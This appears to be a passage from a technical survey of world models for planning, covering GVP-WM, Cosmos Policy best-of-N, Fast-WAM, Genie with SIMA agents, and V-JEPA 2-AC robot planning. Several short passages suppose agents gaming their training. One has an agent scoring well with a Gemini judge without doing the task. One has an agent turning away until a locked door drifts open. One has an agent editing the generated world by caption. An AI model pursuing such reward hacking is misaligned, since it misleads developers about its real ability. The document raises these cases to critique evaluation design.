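The first term keeps the planned states z close to the encoded video zᵛⁱᵈ. The function φ scales each encoding to length one, so that only its direction counts. The second term pulls the last state towards the goal and the third discourages large actions. The λs set the weight of each term. The constraint requires every state to be the one that the world model f predicts from the state before it and the action taken there. (In practice f also receives a short history.)

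A planner that uses CEM chooses only actions, and the states follow from them. GVP-WM treats the states and the actions as separate unknowns and adjusts both by gradient descent. It starts with the states copied from the video and all actions at zero, so at almost every step the states and actions disagree with the world model. The penalty for this disagreement is low at first, which keeps the states near the video. It then rises in stages until the states and actions agree with the world model. GVP-WM uses MPC, so it solves the problem again after every few actions.

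Suppose a block has to move 6 cm in three steps, and the video shows it at 0, 0, 6 and 6 cm. If the world model allows at most 2 cm per step, the only plan that reaches the goal is 0, 2, 4, 6, which keeps the video's direction of motion but not its jump. An inverse-dynamics network would instead have to find one action that moves the block 6 cm.

The paper tests this on Push-T and on Wall, a 2D navigation task, with 50 pairs of start and goal images per setting. Here "UniPi" means inferring actions directly from the same videos.

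| Method | Video | Push-T, 25 steps | Push-T, 50 steps | Push-T, 80 steps | Wall, 25 steps | Wall, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM in DINO-WM | none | 74% | 28% | 6% | 92% | 74% |
| UniPi | Wan2.1 as released | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 14% |
| UniPi | Wan2.1, fine-tuned | 10% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 18% |
| GVP-WM | Wan2.1 as released | 56% | 12% | 4% | 86% | 76% |
| GVP-WM | Wan2.1, fine-tuned | 80% | 30% | 6% | 94% | 90% |
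| GVP-WM | expert's recording | 98% | 72% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

GVP-WM is far better than reading actions off a generated video. The evidence that it beats an ordinary search without video is weaker. On Push-T, GVP-WM with the fine-tuned video succeeds three more times in 50 attempts at 25 steps and once more at 50 steps, differences that could easily be luck. The clearest gain is on the longer Wall task. GVP-WM also plans faster, taking 86 seconds per episode on the shortest Push-T setting, compared with 277 for CEM.

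On the 25-step Push-T problems, GVP-WM did worse with a bad video than with none, solving 56% when it followed a video from the generator as released and 68% when it ignored the video. In the generated videos, the T changed shape, and on Wall the agent sometimes appeared in two places at once. Fine-tuning the generator on 100 demonstrations removed many of these errors, but a pretrained generator is somewhat less appealing if it needs 100 demonstrations for a new environment.

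Blur did much less harm. After the experimenters averaged every ten consecutive frames of an expert's recording, GVP-WM still solved 82% of the shortest Push-T problems, while UniPi solved fewer than 5%. GVP-WM seems to need the video mainly for a rough route.

An expert's recording is feasible by definition, so any failures that remain when one is used must come from the world model or the optimiser. On Push-T at 80 steps, 64% of attempts still fail. The constraint makes a plan consistent with the world model, so if the model mispredicts a push, the plan will be wrong too.

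### Choosing among a policy's imagined futures

World action models produce a picture of the result along with each action sequence. A planner could therefore use little compute by sampling several of these pairs, scoring the pictures, and executing the actions whose picture scores highest.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, measured how much this could help. They used Cosmos Policy, a world action model with 2 billion parameters, in RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks. At each of 48 decision points, they sampled 16 candidates. To find out how each candidate would turn out, they reset the simulator to the same state, executed the candidate's first 16 actions, and let the usual policy finish the attempt.

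A randomly chosen candidate led to success 68.9% of the time. An oracle that picks a successful candidate whenever one exists reached 79.2%, so the available gain was 10.3 percentage points. All of it came from six decisions. At the other 42, either every candidate succeeded or every candidate failed, and the choice made no difference. The gain over random choice is

(1/N) Σ (1 − q₍t₎)

where N is the number of decisions, the sum covers only those with mixed outcomes, and q₍t₎ is the share of candidates that succeed there. That share averaged 17.7%, which gives 6/48 × 0.823, or 10.3%.

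They then used three scores to choose from the same candidates: the policy's estimate of future reward, how similar the predicted image was to the current one, and a vision-language model's judgement of progress. In a second experiment, they took 64 decisions from all phases of the tasks and executed all 32 predicted actions for each.

| How the candidate is chosen | Early decisions | Decisions from all phases |
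|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Policy's own value estimate | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language model | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Oracle | 79.2% | 59.4% |

In the first experiment, the scores recovered none of the available gain. In the second, the value estimate recovered 1.4 of 9.2 points, but most of that disappeared when Yuan and colleagues broke ties at random instead of taking the first candidate. Six mixed decisions in one experiment and 13 in the other are too few to rank the scores against each other, but the scores fell far short of the oracle in both.

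In another test, 17 scoring rules controlled the policy throughout 24 tasks, choosing among four candidates at each decision. The best rule reached 66.8%, compared with 65.9% for the policy without any choice among candidates, and the uncertainty range for the difference ran from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2. Two of the rules that used a vision-language model gave all four candidates the same score at most decisions.

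One likely reason search helped VLP much more than Cosmos Policy is that VLP's candidates began with different instructions, such as pushing the red block or the blue one. Cosmos Policy's candidates were samples from one policy following one instruction, and the pixel values in their predicted images differed by only 0.6% on average. But simply making the candidates more varied isn't enough. When Yuan and colleagues picked subsets whose actions differed more, the oracle did no better than with the first few samples.

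Their experiments couldn't settle whether the predicted pictures lack the relevant information or the scores fail to reflect it. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) suggests the problem is the scores. A probe, a simple predictor fitted to the model's internal data, ranked candidates with a correlation of 0.19 to their real outcomes when given the imagined future, and 0.15 when given the real one. The correlation for the model's own value estimate was only 0.01. The estimate had mostly learned to distinguish easy situations from hard ones, which is little help in comparing two actions in the same situation. A correlation of 0.19 is still weak, so a better score would probably recover only part of the gain.

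### Whether the policy needs an imagined future

Generating video takes most of a world action model's computing time. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the generated video is worth that time. Its policy learns to predict video during training, but its action network never receives the future frames. At run time, the policy processes the current image once and outputs actions. The paper compares this policy with two versions that generate future video while acting and one trained without video prediction.

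| Version | RoboTwin (two-armed tasks) | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| No future at run time | 91.8% | 97.6% |
| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video prediction in training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Skipping video generation at decision time barely reduced performance, while leaving out video training reduced it by 4 to 8 points. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM needed 190 milliseconds per decision, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first. Yuan and colleagues concluded that video prediction may be useful mainly for what the network learns from it.

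Those tests used tasks from the training set. In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same video model and training budget and found the same tie on familiar LIBERO tasks. They then changed the conditions. The last column shows results for Simple-WAM, their policy, which feeds pure noise into the slots for future frames and runs the video model once, without turning the noise into a picture.

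| LIBERO test | Generates the future | No future | One pass over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed cameras, lighting, wording and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, no data | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, video without action labels | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |

The policy with no future did worse on every test. But a finished video wasn't necessary. Simple-WAM took 75 milliseconds per decision, compared with 287 for full generation and 62 for no future. Replacing the noise with zeros cut success on new tasks in one part of LIBERO from 97% to 10%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, in which the video model always received noise in those slots and learned to generate a future from it.

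The gap can be much larger. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of policy on DROID, a collection of 95,000 robot recordings from 564 scenes, and tested them on tasks and scenes not in DROID. The policy that generated a future succeeded in 96.7% of simulated trials and 80.0% of real ones, while the policy with Fast-WAM's design succeeded in 9.2% and 13.3%. When asked to put three blocks in a bowl, the Fast-WAM policy usually placed one but never all three, and in some trials it handled objects that the instruction hadn't mentioned.

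Kapoor and colleagues also avoided most of the computation. In their video model, each noise sample leads to one particular future. During training, they run this process backwards to find the noise that would produce the demonstrated future, run the video model once from that noise, and train the action network on its internal activations, so the network always learns from a future that matches the demonstrated actions. At run time, random noise is enough. Their policy reached 93.3% in simulation, and a variant with a faster action network reached 85.0% on the real robot. Matching the noise made little difference on LIBERO, so it probably matters mainly for data as varied as DROID.

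*Utility-WAM* (2026) reports that a generated future helps on long tasks, changes little on standard ones and causes severe failures on tasks that need precision. It adds a small network that decides when a future is worth generating, which avoids up to 75.5% of video generation. In *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), adding strong noise to the predicted future raised a policy's action error by only 4% to 6% in simulation, so that policy's actions depended only slightly on the details of its video.

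Overall, the evidence favours letting the policy compute something about the future, and counts against Fast-WAM's design when the task or scene is new. It gives little reason to finish generating the video, unless a planner has to compare outcomes and so needs something to score.

The last two rows of the LIBERO table matter most for a user with a new goal. With no data on the new tasks, the best of the three policies completed only one in ten. The DROID policies did far better on tasks they hadn't seen, probably because DROID contains so many similar ones. Training the video model on recordings of the LIBERO tasks, without the robot's commands, raised success to about 70%. A user may therefore be able to add a goal by filming the task and training the video model on the recording.

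## The Genie models: agents pursuing goals in generated worlds

Google DeepMind trained its first Genie model only on video, using 30,000 hours of internet footage of platform games, in which a character runs and jumps through a two-dimensional level (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, *Genie*, 2024). The footage didn't record which buttons the players pressed, but the model learned a set of controls from it. A user supplies a picture, such as a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, and then steers the character through it frame by frame.

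### Controls learned from unlabelled video

Genie 1 has three parts, with 10.7 billion parameters in total. The tokenizer compresses each frame into a grid of codes from a learned set of 1,024. The latent action model infers an action that connects consecutive frames. The dynamics model predicts the codes of the next frame from an action and the codes of past frames, and the tokenizer turns the predicted codes back into a picture.

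The latent action model learns by compression. Its encoder receives the past frames and the next one, but can output only one of eight codes. Its decoder must reconstruct the next frame from the past frames and that code. The past frames already show the level and the character, so the code is most useful if it adds information they don't contain, such as which way the character moves.

Suppose in similar scenes the character steps left in a third of the clips, steps right in another third and jumps in the rest. Without a code, the decoder can do little better than predict a blur of all three. If the encoder always uses code 2 for left, 5 for right and 7 for a jump, the decoder can predict every clip correctly, so training favours a scheme like this. The codes are called latent actions.

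After training, Bruce and colleagues discard all of the latent action model except its eight codes, and the player picks one code for each frame. A new player has to try the codes to learn what they do, but each code's effect stayed the same from one picture to another. The effects included moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing. A separate model, trained on robot recordings without the motor commands, learned codes that move the arm down, up and left.

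A code could partly describe a scrolling camera or a moving enemy, because these also change the next frame and nothing in this training limits the codes to the player's choices. Using more codes improved the model but made it harder for people and agents to play. *Learning Generative Interactive Environments By Trained Agent Exploration* (2024) reimplements Genie and includes a variant that takes an agent's real actions, which avoids the uncertainty of inferring them.

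To measure how much the actions matter, Bruce and colleagues generated clips with actions inferred from the real video, and again with random actions:

effect of actions = PSNR(real frame, frame from inferred actions) − PSNR(real frame, frame from random actions)

PSNR is a standard measure of how closely two images match. The test here is how far the PSNR between generated and real frames falls when random latent actions replace the ones inferred from the real video. If the model ignored its actions, the difference would be about zero. On platform games it was 1.91 when the latent action model received raw pixels and 1.33 when it received the tokenizer's codes, although the version with codes generated slightly better video. Bruce and colleagues chose raw pixels, which would also suit a planner better.

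### Reusing the controls to imitate an expert

Bruce and colleagues then tested the latent actions on CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly absent from the training videos. They had recordings of an expert agent playing it, and used them as follows:

1. The latent action model labelled each step of the recordings with one of its eight codes.
2. A policy learned to predict the expert's next code from the screen.
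3. A small set of steps with recorded button presses showed which buttons went with each code.
4. During play, the policy chose a code, and a lookup table built from those steps supplied the button press.

With only 200 labelled samples, the policy solved as many levels as one trained on the expert's real actions. The lookup table doesn't depend on what is on the screen, so it can work only if each code means much the same thing throughout the game. Its success is good evidence that the inferred controls are meaningful. But the policy played the real CoinRun without using the dynamics model, so the test doesn't show whether Genie 1's predictions are good enough for choosing actions. The policy was also limited to the expert's goal.

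### Genie 2, 3 and 4

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) moved to three-dimensional worlds and replaced the eight codes with a keyboard and mouse. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) added text prompts and real-time play at 24 frames per second. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current model on 27 October 2026. Three weeks later, the model became available to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). The details of Genie 4 below come from Google DeepMind's model page, *Genie 4*.

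| Model | Inputs | Duration | Memory | Limits that Google states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 1 | An image, then one of eight learned actions per frame | No figure given | 16 frames | Can generate unrealistic futures; runs at about one frame per second |
| Genie 2 | An image, then keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute, mostly 10 to 20 seconds | Can redraw places that left the view; no length given | Real-time play lowers the quality |
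| Genie 3 | Text, then navigation controls and typed events | A few minutes | About a minute | Agents can perform few kinds of action; interactions between several agents are inaccurate |
| Genie 4 | Text or an image, then navigation and live text prompts | Around a minute | No length given | Details and objects drift; interactions between several agents are inaccurate |

Genie 4 has sound and more realistic scenes, but its sessions are shorter than Genie 3's. The usable part of a session can also be shorter than the stated duration. Engadget's *Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports that Genie 2 often began to hallucinate well before its one-minute limit. Dreamer 4's task of finding a diamond takes a skilled player about 20 minutes, which is longer than a session with any of these models.

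### SIMA agents in generated worlds

Google DeepMind tests the worlds with SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. SIMA receives the screen image and sends keyboard and mouse actions, as a human player would, so it can act in a generated world as it does in a game.

Parker-Holder and colleagues used Genie 2 to turn one image into a forest with two houses, then told the SIMA agent to open the blue door in one run and the red door in another. In a cave with three archways, they told it to go up the stairs, to go where the plants were, or to take the middle door. They also sent it behind a house to check whether the world stayed consistent. For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave the agent several goals in each world. Both announcements show examples of these runs but give no success rates.

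The agent's successor accepts a wider range of goals. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's family of language models, and trained first on recordings of people playing games and then with reinforcement learning. The first SIMA was limited to the vocabulary of its training instructions. SIMA 2 can find "the house colored like a ripe tomato", follow instructions in French or emojis, and take a sketch of a tree as a request to find one and interact with it. These abilities come from Gemini, but without the gameplay training, two Gemini models succeeded on only 3.2% and 7.0% of tasks in the training games and environments.

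SIMA 2 could also navigate to landmarks in photorealistic Genie 3 worlds, although it had trained only in games and research environments. The paper gives examples from this first test in Genie 3 but no success rates. It does report success rates for two unfamiliar games, where SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points.

In a second experiment, SIMA 2 trained inside Genie 3. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 learned from its own scored attempts. It trained on tasks in urban worlds, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and was tested on tasks in natural landscapes, such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the natural ones.

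The improvement in natural landscapes suggests that SIMA 2 learned more than how to navigate particular streets. But Gemini supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so an agent that had learned to get high scores from Gemini without doing the task would also appear to improve. The reinforcement learning inside UniSim had a similar weakness.

ASKA, a Viking survival game, provided a better test of the same training method because the game's own rules determine whether the agent has built a shelter. After SIMA 2 had practised there, the researchers manually instructed it through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. It got much further than it had before practising and built a shelter within an hour. Genie worlds have no such rules, and the Genie experiment tested the trained agent only in other Genie worlds.

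### Keeping the goal out of the simulator

Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 is "not aware of the agent's goal" and predicts the future from the agent's actions. Suppose a user tells SIMA to open the blue door and it walks to the red one. A simulator that had received the instruction might turn the red door blue, much as UniSim turned a table into a sink when given the instruction "wash hands". Genie 3 receives SIMA's movements but not the instruction, so SIMA has to walk to the blue door to succeed. Hafner and colleagues kept the task from influencing Dreamer 4's video predictions for a similar reason.

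The predictions can still be too optimistic. If people in the training videos usually open the doors they walk up to, the model may predict that even doors that should be locked will open, and an agent trained in the generated world could learn to exploit this.

The Genie 2 and Genie 3 demonstrations couldn't reveal these problems. The agent appears to reach its goal, but there is no real door to compare with the generated one. A better test would run the same policies in a generated world and in the real scene it copies, then compare their success rates. Wang and colleagues did this for the Interactive World Simulator, but the SIMA experiments in Genie worlds don't include this comparison.

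### What Gemini does in Genie 4

Genie 3 also lets users alter the state of the world with text, as Ball and Spencer describe in their conference talk *Genie 3*. A user types an event, such as a change in the weather or the arrival of a new character, and the model generates it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter list as one limitation that the agent itself doesn't necessarily perform these events. In their demonstrations, SIMA pursued its goals with navigation actions, so it had to walk to the door.

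Text has a larger role in Genie 4. According to Google DeepMind, Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, plan events as the world changes, and help keep the simulation coherent. In a robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon writes a multi-step plan for a task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while it generates the video. Gemini therefore steers the world by describing what should happen. Google DeepMind's account doesn't mention any motor commands from Gemini.

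This removes the separation that Genie 3 had. A caption such as "the robot picks up the cup" includes the desired result, so Genie 4 may generate a successful grasp even if a real arm would drop the cup. One prompt on Google DeepMind's page describes a robot arm that dispenses liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Pipetting doesn't normally cause sparks, so any sparks in the video would come from the prompt. That is useful to a filmmaker, but an engineer learns little about whether a robot's plan would work if the prompt already specifies the outcome.

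The demonstration resembles UniPi, except that Gemini breaks the task into steps and supplies them while the video runs. A robot would still need motor commands that produce the same result in reality, and Google DeepMind does not report any trial on a real robot.

An agent that could write captions as well as move could reach some goals by editing the world. If told to get past a locked door, it could ask for the door to open. According to Google DeepMind's page, text can change a Genie 4 world, and Gemini's plan for a task enters the world as text. The page doesn't mention an agent reaching its goal through an edit, or a rule to prevent this. It lists teaching new skills to agents such as SIMA as a future application. Developers who do this could use text to set up the scene and introduce surprises, but limit the agent to physical actions.

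### A door that has to stay shut

Google DeepMind acknowledges that visual details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4. This drift is more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, after several complex text edits, and when the user moves around the scene. An agent that explores a building while Gemini steers events would meet all three conditions.

In a conventional game, the program stores whether each door is open or shut. A Google researcher explains in Google's *Ask a Techspert* that Genie has no game engine running in the background. A door stays shut only if the model keeps generating it shut, based on whatever it retains from earlier frames. Genie 1 could draw on 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video, while Genie 3 can draw on about a minute. In one Genie 3 example, the trees beside a building looked the same after going out of view and returning. Oasis, the earlier *Minecraft*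 model, did much worse. Willison (2024) found that looking straight up at the sky or down at the ground replaced the whole world with a new one.

Suppose an agent shuts a door to keep an animal out of a kitchen, then fetches something from the far end of the house. If the simulator shows the door open when the agent returns, the plan has failed even though every action was right. If this happens often during training, the agent may learn that shutting doors is pointless. SIMA 2 also has a short memory, so the agent and the simulator may both have lost the information that the door was shut.

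Drift can also make a bad plan succeed. An agent in front of a locked door could keep turning away and back until the model generates an open door, and a reward model that scores the video may count this as a success. The agent would then learn a trick that doesn't work in a real building.

Even rare changes add up over a long task. If a door had a 2% chance of changing each time it went out of view, it would have about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of staying the same after going out of view 20 times. The 2% is a made-up example, as Google DeepMind gives no rate for Genie 4. The later section on physical errors covers benchmarks that measure such failures in generated video.

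Changes can happen in full view too. In one outtake from Genie 2, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing. A planner comparing two actions could wrongly attribute the ghost to one of them.

Most SIMA 2 tasks in Genie 3 involved navigation, which requires relatively little consistency from the generated world. For example, if the agent is told to walk to a red mushroom, the mushroom has to stay in place only until the agent reaches it. Putting an object away, locking it up and coming back for it later would be a much harder test.

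### Searching over actions in a Genie world

SIMA chooses its actions directly, but a planner could instead search over action sequences in a Genie model. Genie 2 can generate different videos from the same starting frame when the player takes different actions, as such a search requires. But the Genie 1 paper, Google's pages on Genie 2, 3 and 4, and the SIMA 2 paper report no search over action sequences. Google presents the models mainly as places to train and test agents.

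One obstacle is the amount of computation. Terver and colleagues' planner for Push-T evaluates 9,000 sequences of six steps to make one plan. If each step took one frame, Genie 1 would have to generate 54,000 frames, which would take 15 hours at one frame per second. Genie 3 is much faster, but 9,000 ten-second rollouts would still take one copy 25 hours at its normal speed. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

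Searching over fewer, longer actions, as Video Language Planning does, would be more practical. It would still require a way to score each generated video, and the scores that Yuan and colleagues tried with Cosmos Policy did little better than choosing at random.

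## V-JEPA 2-AC: a robot arm that plans toward goal images

Searching over actions takes far less computation if the world model doesn't have to generate pictures. V-JEPA 2-AC, the latent world model from the first section, plans toward goal images without generating any, and Meta used it to control real robot arms in June 2025. According to Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025), robots can use the model with unfamiliar objects in places that contributed no training data. In the tests, the method worked for short movements and for longer tasks that people had divided into steps.

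### Training on video, then on a robot

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, in *V-JEPA 2*, began with an encoder of about a billion parameters. They trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images, without labels or robot actions. Training hides parts of each clip. The encoder processes the parts that remain, and a small predictor network uses the result to predict the encodings of the hidden parts:

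pretraining loss = ‖P(E(visible parts), positions of the gaps) − Ē(whole clip)‖₁

The loss covers only the hidden parts. The double bars with a small 1 stand for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between matching entries in two lists of numbers. For example, the L1 distance between (2, 5, 1) and (3, 3, 1) is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. Ē is a running average of earlier versions of the encoder. Training never adjusts it directly, which helps prevent collapse.

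Because the target is an encoding, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details that a video generator has to draw, such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree.

This encoder does not model the effects of a robot's commands. Assran and colleagues therefore froze it and trained a new 300-million-parameter (approximately) predictor on less than 62 hours of DROID recordings of a Franka arm under human control. The video was cut into four-second clips at four frames per second. The clips included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards or task descriptions. Each action is seven numbers that give the change in the gripper's position, orientation and opening from one frame to the next.

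The predictor minimises the sum of two losses. Here z₍k₎ is the encoding of frame k, s₍k₎ the state of the gripper and a₍k₎ the action:

one-step loss = (1/15) Σ ‖P(a₁…a₍k₎, s₁…s₍k₎, z₁…z₍k₎) − z₍k+1₎‖₁, for k = 1 to 15

two-step loss = ‖P(a₁, a₂; s₁, z₁) − z₃‖₁

The one-step loss uses teacher forcing, meaning the predictor always receives the encodings of the recorded frames, even if its last prediction was wrong. In the two-step loss, the predictor receives only the starting frame and has to use its own prediction of frame 2 to predict frame 3. This prepares it for rollouts, because the loss also penalises errors in frame 3 that result from errors in frame 2, such as placing the gripper a centimetre too far left.

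To check what the predictor had learned, Assran and colleagues trained another network to turn encodings back into pictures. When they fed the predictor a series of arm movements, the cup in the pictures moved with the arm if the gripper was closed and stayed where it was if the gripper was open. In a longer rollout, the cup ended up slightly lower than in the real recording.

### One decision

The cost of a plan is the L1 distance between the predicted encoding and the encoding of the goal image:

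cost(a₁…a₍T₎) = ‖P(a₁…a₍T₎; s, z) − z₍goal₎‖₁

In the robot tests T was 1, so the planner considered only the next action. One decision goes like this:

1. The camera takes a picture, and the encoder turns it into a grid of 16 by 16 cells with 1,408 numbers in each. The goal image has an encoding of the same shape.
2. The planner samples 800 actions and computes the cost of each.
3. It runs ten rounds of CEM in this way, keeping the ten best actions each time.
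4. The arm executes the centre of the final bell curves. When it has stopped, the camera takes a new picture and the planner starts over.

This takes 8,000 predictions and about 16 seconds on a single RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, or 2 milliseconds per prediction.

Assran and colleagues plotted the cost for a case where the correct movement was known to be 10 cm along one axis. The cost was lowest at about 5 cm in the right direction, so the arm would have moved only half the distance. Replanning corrects much of this error. If each movement covered half the remaining distance, the gap would shrink from 10 cm to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. In three tests of reaching for a position, the gripper got closer with every step and ended within 4 cm of its goal.

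The plotted cost also sloped fairly smoothly down to its minimum. That makes the search easy, at least for moving an empty gripper.

### Two unfamiliar laboratories

Assran and colleagues tested the planner on Franka arms in two laboratories that don't appear in DROID, and collected no training data in either. They compared it with Octo, a robot policy that takes a goal image and outputs actions without a search. Octo had already learned from more than a million robot recordings, and they fine-tuned it on all of DROID with hindsight relabelling, using frames up to 20 time steps later as goals.

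Each laboratory ran ten trials per task, so each figure in the table rests on 20 trials.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

The differences on the cup tasks are far too large to be due to chance. V-JEPA 2-AC and Octo are practically tied on moving with a box. V-JEPA 2-AC grasped the box in only five of 20 attempts, and Octo never did. Grasping either object requires precision. The robot usually picks up the cup by putting one finger inside it and gripping the rim, so a small error in position makes it miss. The box can be gripped in many places, but only if the fingers open wide enough.

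The robot did better at picking up and placing the box than at just grasping it, which is odd because it has to grasp the box before it can place it. The starting positions or scoring rules may have differed between the tasks.

The comparison shows that planning with a latent model can beat Octo, a policy trained on far more robot data. But planning may not be the reason for the difference, because V-JEPA 2-AC also had an encoder trained on a million hours of video, and Octo did not. A comparison with a policy built on the same encoder would have been more informative.

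### Against a video world model

The other comparison uses the same planning method with a different model, Nvidia's video generator Cosmos. The version tested has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of video. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned it on DROID to accept robot actions, and adjusted its training to improve the results. Each planner used CEM and measured the distance to the goal in its own model's encoding. The team ran ten trials per task in one of the two laboratories.

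| | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per round | 80 | 800 |
| Time per action | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 0% | 50% |

The Cosmos planner took 15 times as long as V-JEPA 2-AC to plan each action, even with a tenth as many samples. Each Cosmos prediction took about 0.3 seconds, 150 times as long as one from V-JEPA 2-AC. At 800 samples per round, Cosmos would have needed about 40 minutes per action, or about 12 hours for a pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions.

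The table is a fair comparison for someone who wants a working robot today, and latent planning performs much better. But it doesn't show whether Cosmos predicts the effects of actions less accurately than V-JEPA 2-AC. With only 80 samples, the search may have missed good grasps that Cosmos would have predicted correctly. Cosmos's encodings could also matter, because they are designed for reconstructing images, and distances between them may be a poor measure of progress on a task. Running V-JEPA 2-AC with 80 samples would have shown how much of the gap came from the search.

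### Which goal images work

The cost function doesn't restrict which goals the user can choose. Some irrelevant differences between the goal image and the current scene also have little effect on planning. For example, if someone has put a book on the table since the goal image was taken, the book adds roughly the same amount to the cost of every action, so the planner's choice barely changes.

The goal image has to show the scene from the robot's own camera, because the cost function compares the two encodings cell by cell. It also has to show the finished task, so somebody has to set up the result beforehand. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) made the goal images for *RoboJEPA*, a larger successor from Meta, by moving the robot through a preset motion and placing the object by hand where the gripper could hold it. This is fine for an experiment but would be an awkward way to ask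 a household robot to put away a cup. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that language would often be more natural.

The goal also has to be reachable by a series of steps that each make the scene look more like the photograph. Suppose the photograph shows a cup on a plate with the gripper beside it. Moving the empty gripper toward the plate brings the arm closer to its position in the photograph, while fetching the cup first may move it further away. A planner that looks only one action ahead is therefore likely to go to the plate without the cup.

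For pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the planner three goal images in sequence. The first shows the robot gripping the object, the second shows the object near its destination, and the third shows it in place. The planner worked toward the first image for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four, switching on schedule whether or not it had reached the subgoal. If the gripper missed the object in the first four steps, the arm would still move on to the destination without it.

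So people had already worked out that the robot should grasp, carry and then place, and roughly how long each step should take. The model still had to find the movements, which is hard, and the success rates of 80% and 65% measure only that part of the problem. Terver and colleagues accurately describe the method as greedy planning with image subgoals. Meta also lists predicting at a single time scale as a limitation. The next section covers planners that find intermediate steps themselves.

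V-JEPA 2-AC did worse in later tests without such help. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), every planner started from a V-JEPA 2-AC model fine-tuned on 180 human-controlled demonstrations. The ordinary V-JEPA 2-AC planner succeeded in 24 of 120 trials over six real-robot tasks. On one of these tasks, opening a drawer blocked by a cup, it succeeded in 3 of 20 trials. The arm has to move the cup aside first, and the distance between encodings is a poor guide to such detours. The paper's own planner moved the cup and succeeded in 12 of 20.

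### Finding a place for the camera

V-JEPA 2-AC receives commands such as "5 cm along the x-axis" and has to infer from the image which way the x-axis points, even though the base of the robot is often out of view. Assran and colleagues tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well in all their experiments, and kept the camera there. The success rates therefore come from a favourable setup.

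To measure the effect of camera position, they moved the camera around the table, from about 35 to 85 degrees away from the robot's base, and recorded 200 random arm movements at each position. For every pair of consecutive frames, they searched for the action that best explained the change according to the model and compared it with the real action. The average error was about 1.6 cm for movements of about 5 cm. Most of the error was a rotation, which grew almost in proportion to the camera's angle.

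Replanning largely corrects for a moderate rotation. If the target is 10 cm away and the arm moves the right distance but 20 degrees off course, it ends up 3.5 cm from the target. If the next step is also 20 degrees off, 1.2 cm remains. At 60 degrees, however, the arm would end each step as far from the target as it began. Direction errors matter more in a grasp than in a reach, because an arm that approaches from the side can knock the cup over before the planner gets another image.

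Because the error is regular, a robot could correct it by making some random movements, estimating the rotation from them, and turning all later commands by the same angle. Assran and colleagues suggest this but didn't use it in their experiments. When they trained on DROID's left and right cameras together without telling the model which was which, performance fell. RoboJEPA solves that part of the problem by giving the model a label for each camera.

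### A limit on each movement

The planner can't choose any action it likes. During the search, Assran and colleagues limited each movement of the gripper to about 13 cm, because larger actions were "relatively out-of-distribution for the models". They applied the same limit to Cosmos. (They describe the permitted region as an L1 ball with a radius of 0.075, which would allow only 7.5 cm. The figure of 13 cm fits a limit of 7.5 cm on each of the three axes, as √3 × 7.5 ≈ 13.)

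In the training clips, each action is the arm's movement over a quarter of a second. A person steering a robot rarely moves it 30 cm in that time, so the predictor was trained on few examples of movements that large. The search would still try them. It starts by sampling from normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, so if the unit is the metre, most of the first samples would be far larger than any movement in the recordings.

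If a goal is 30 cm away with a bottle in between, a planner with no limit on movement size could consider a single 30 cm movement. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper arrives and the bottle stays upright, the planner chooses that movement and the arm knocks the bottle over. The planner has exploited an error in the model, as with the hard shove in the first section's example. With the limit, the arm needs at least three movements, each of a size covered by the model's training data, and the planner gets a new picture after each one.

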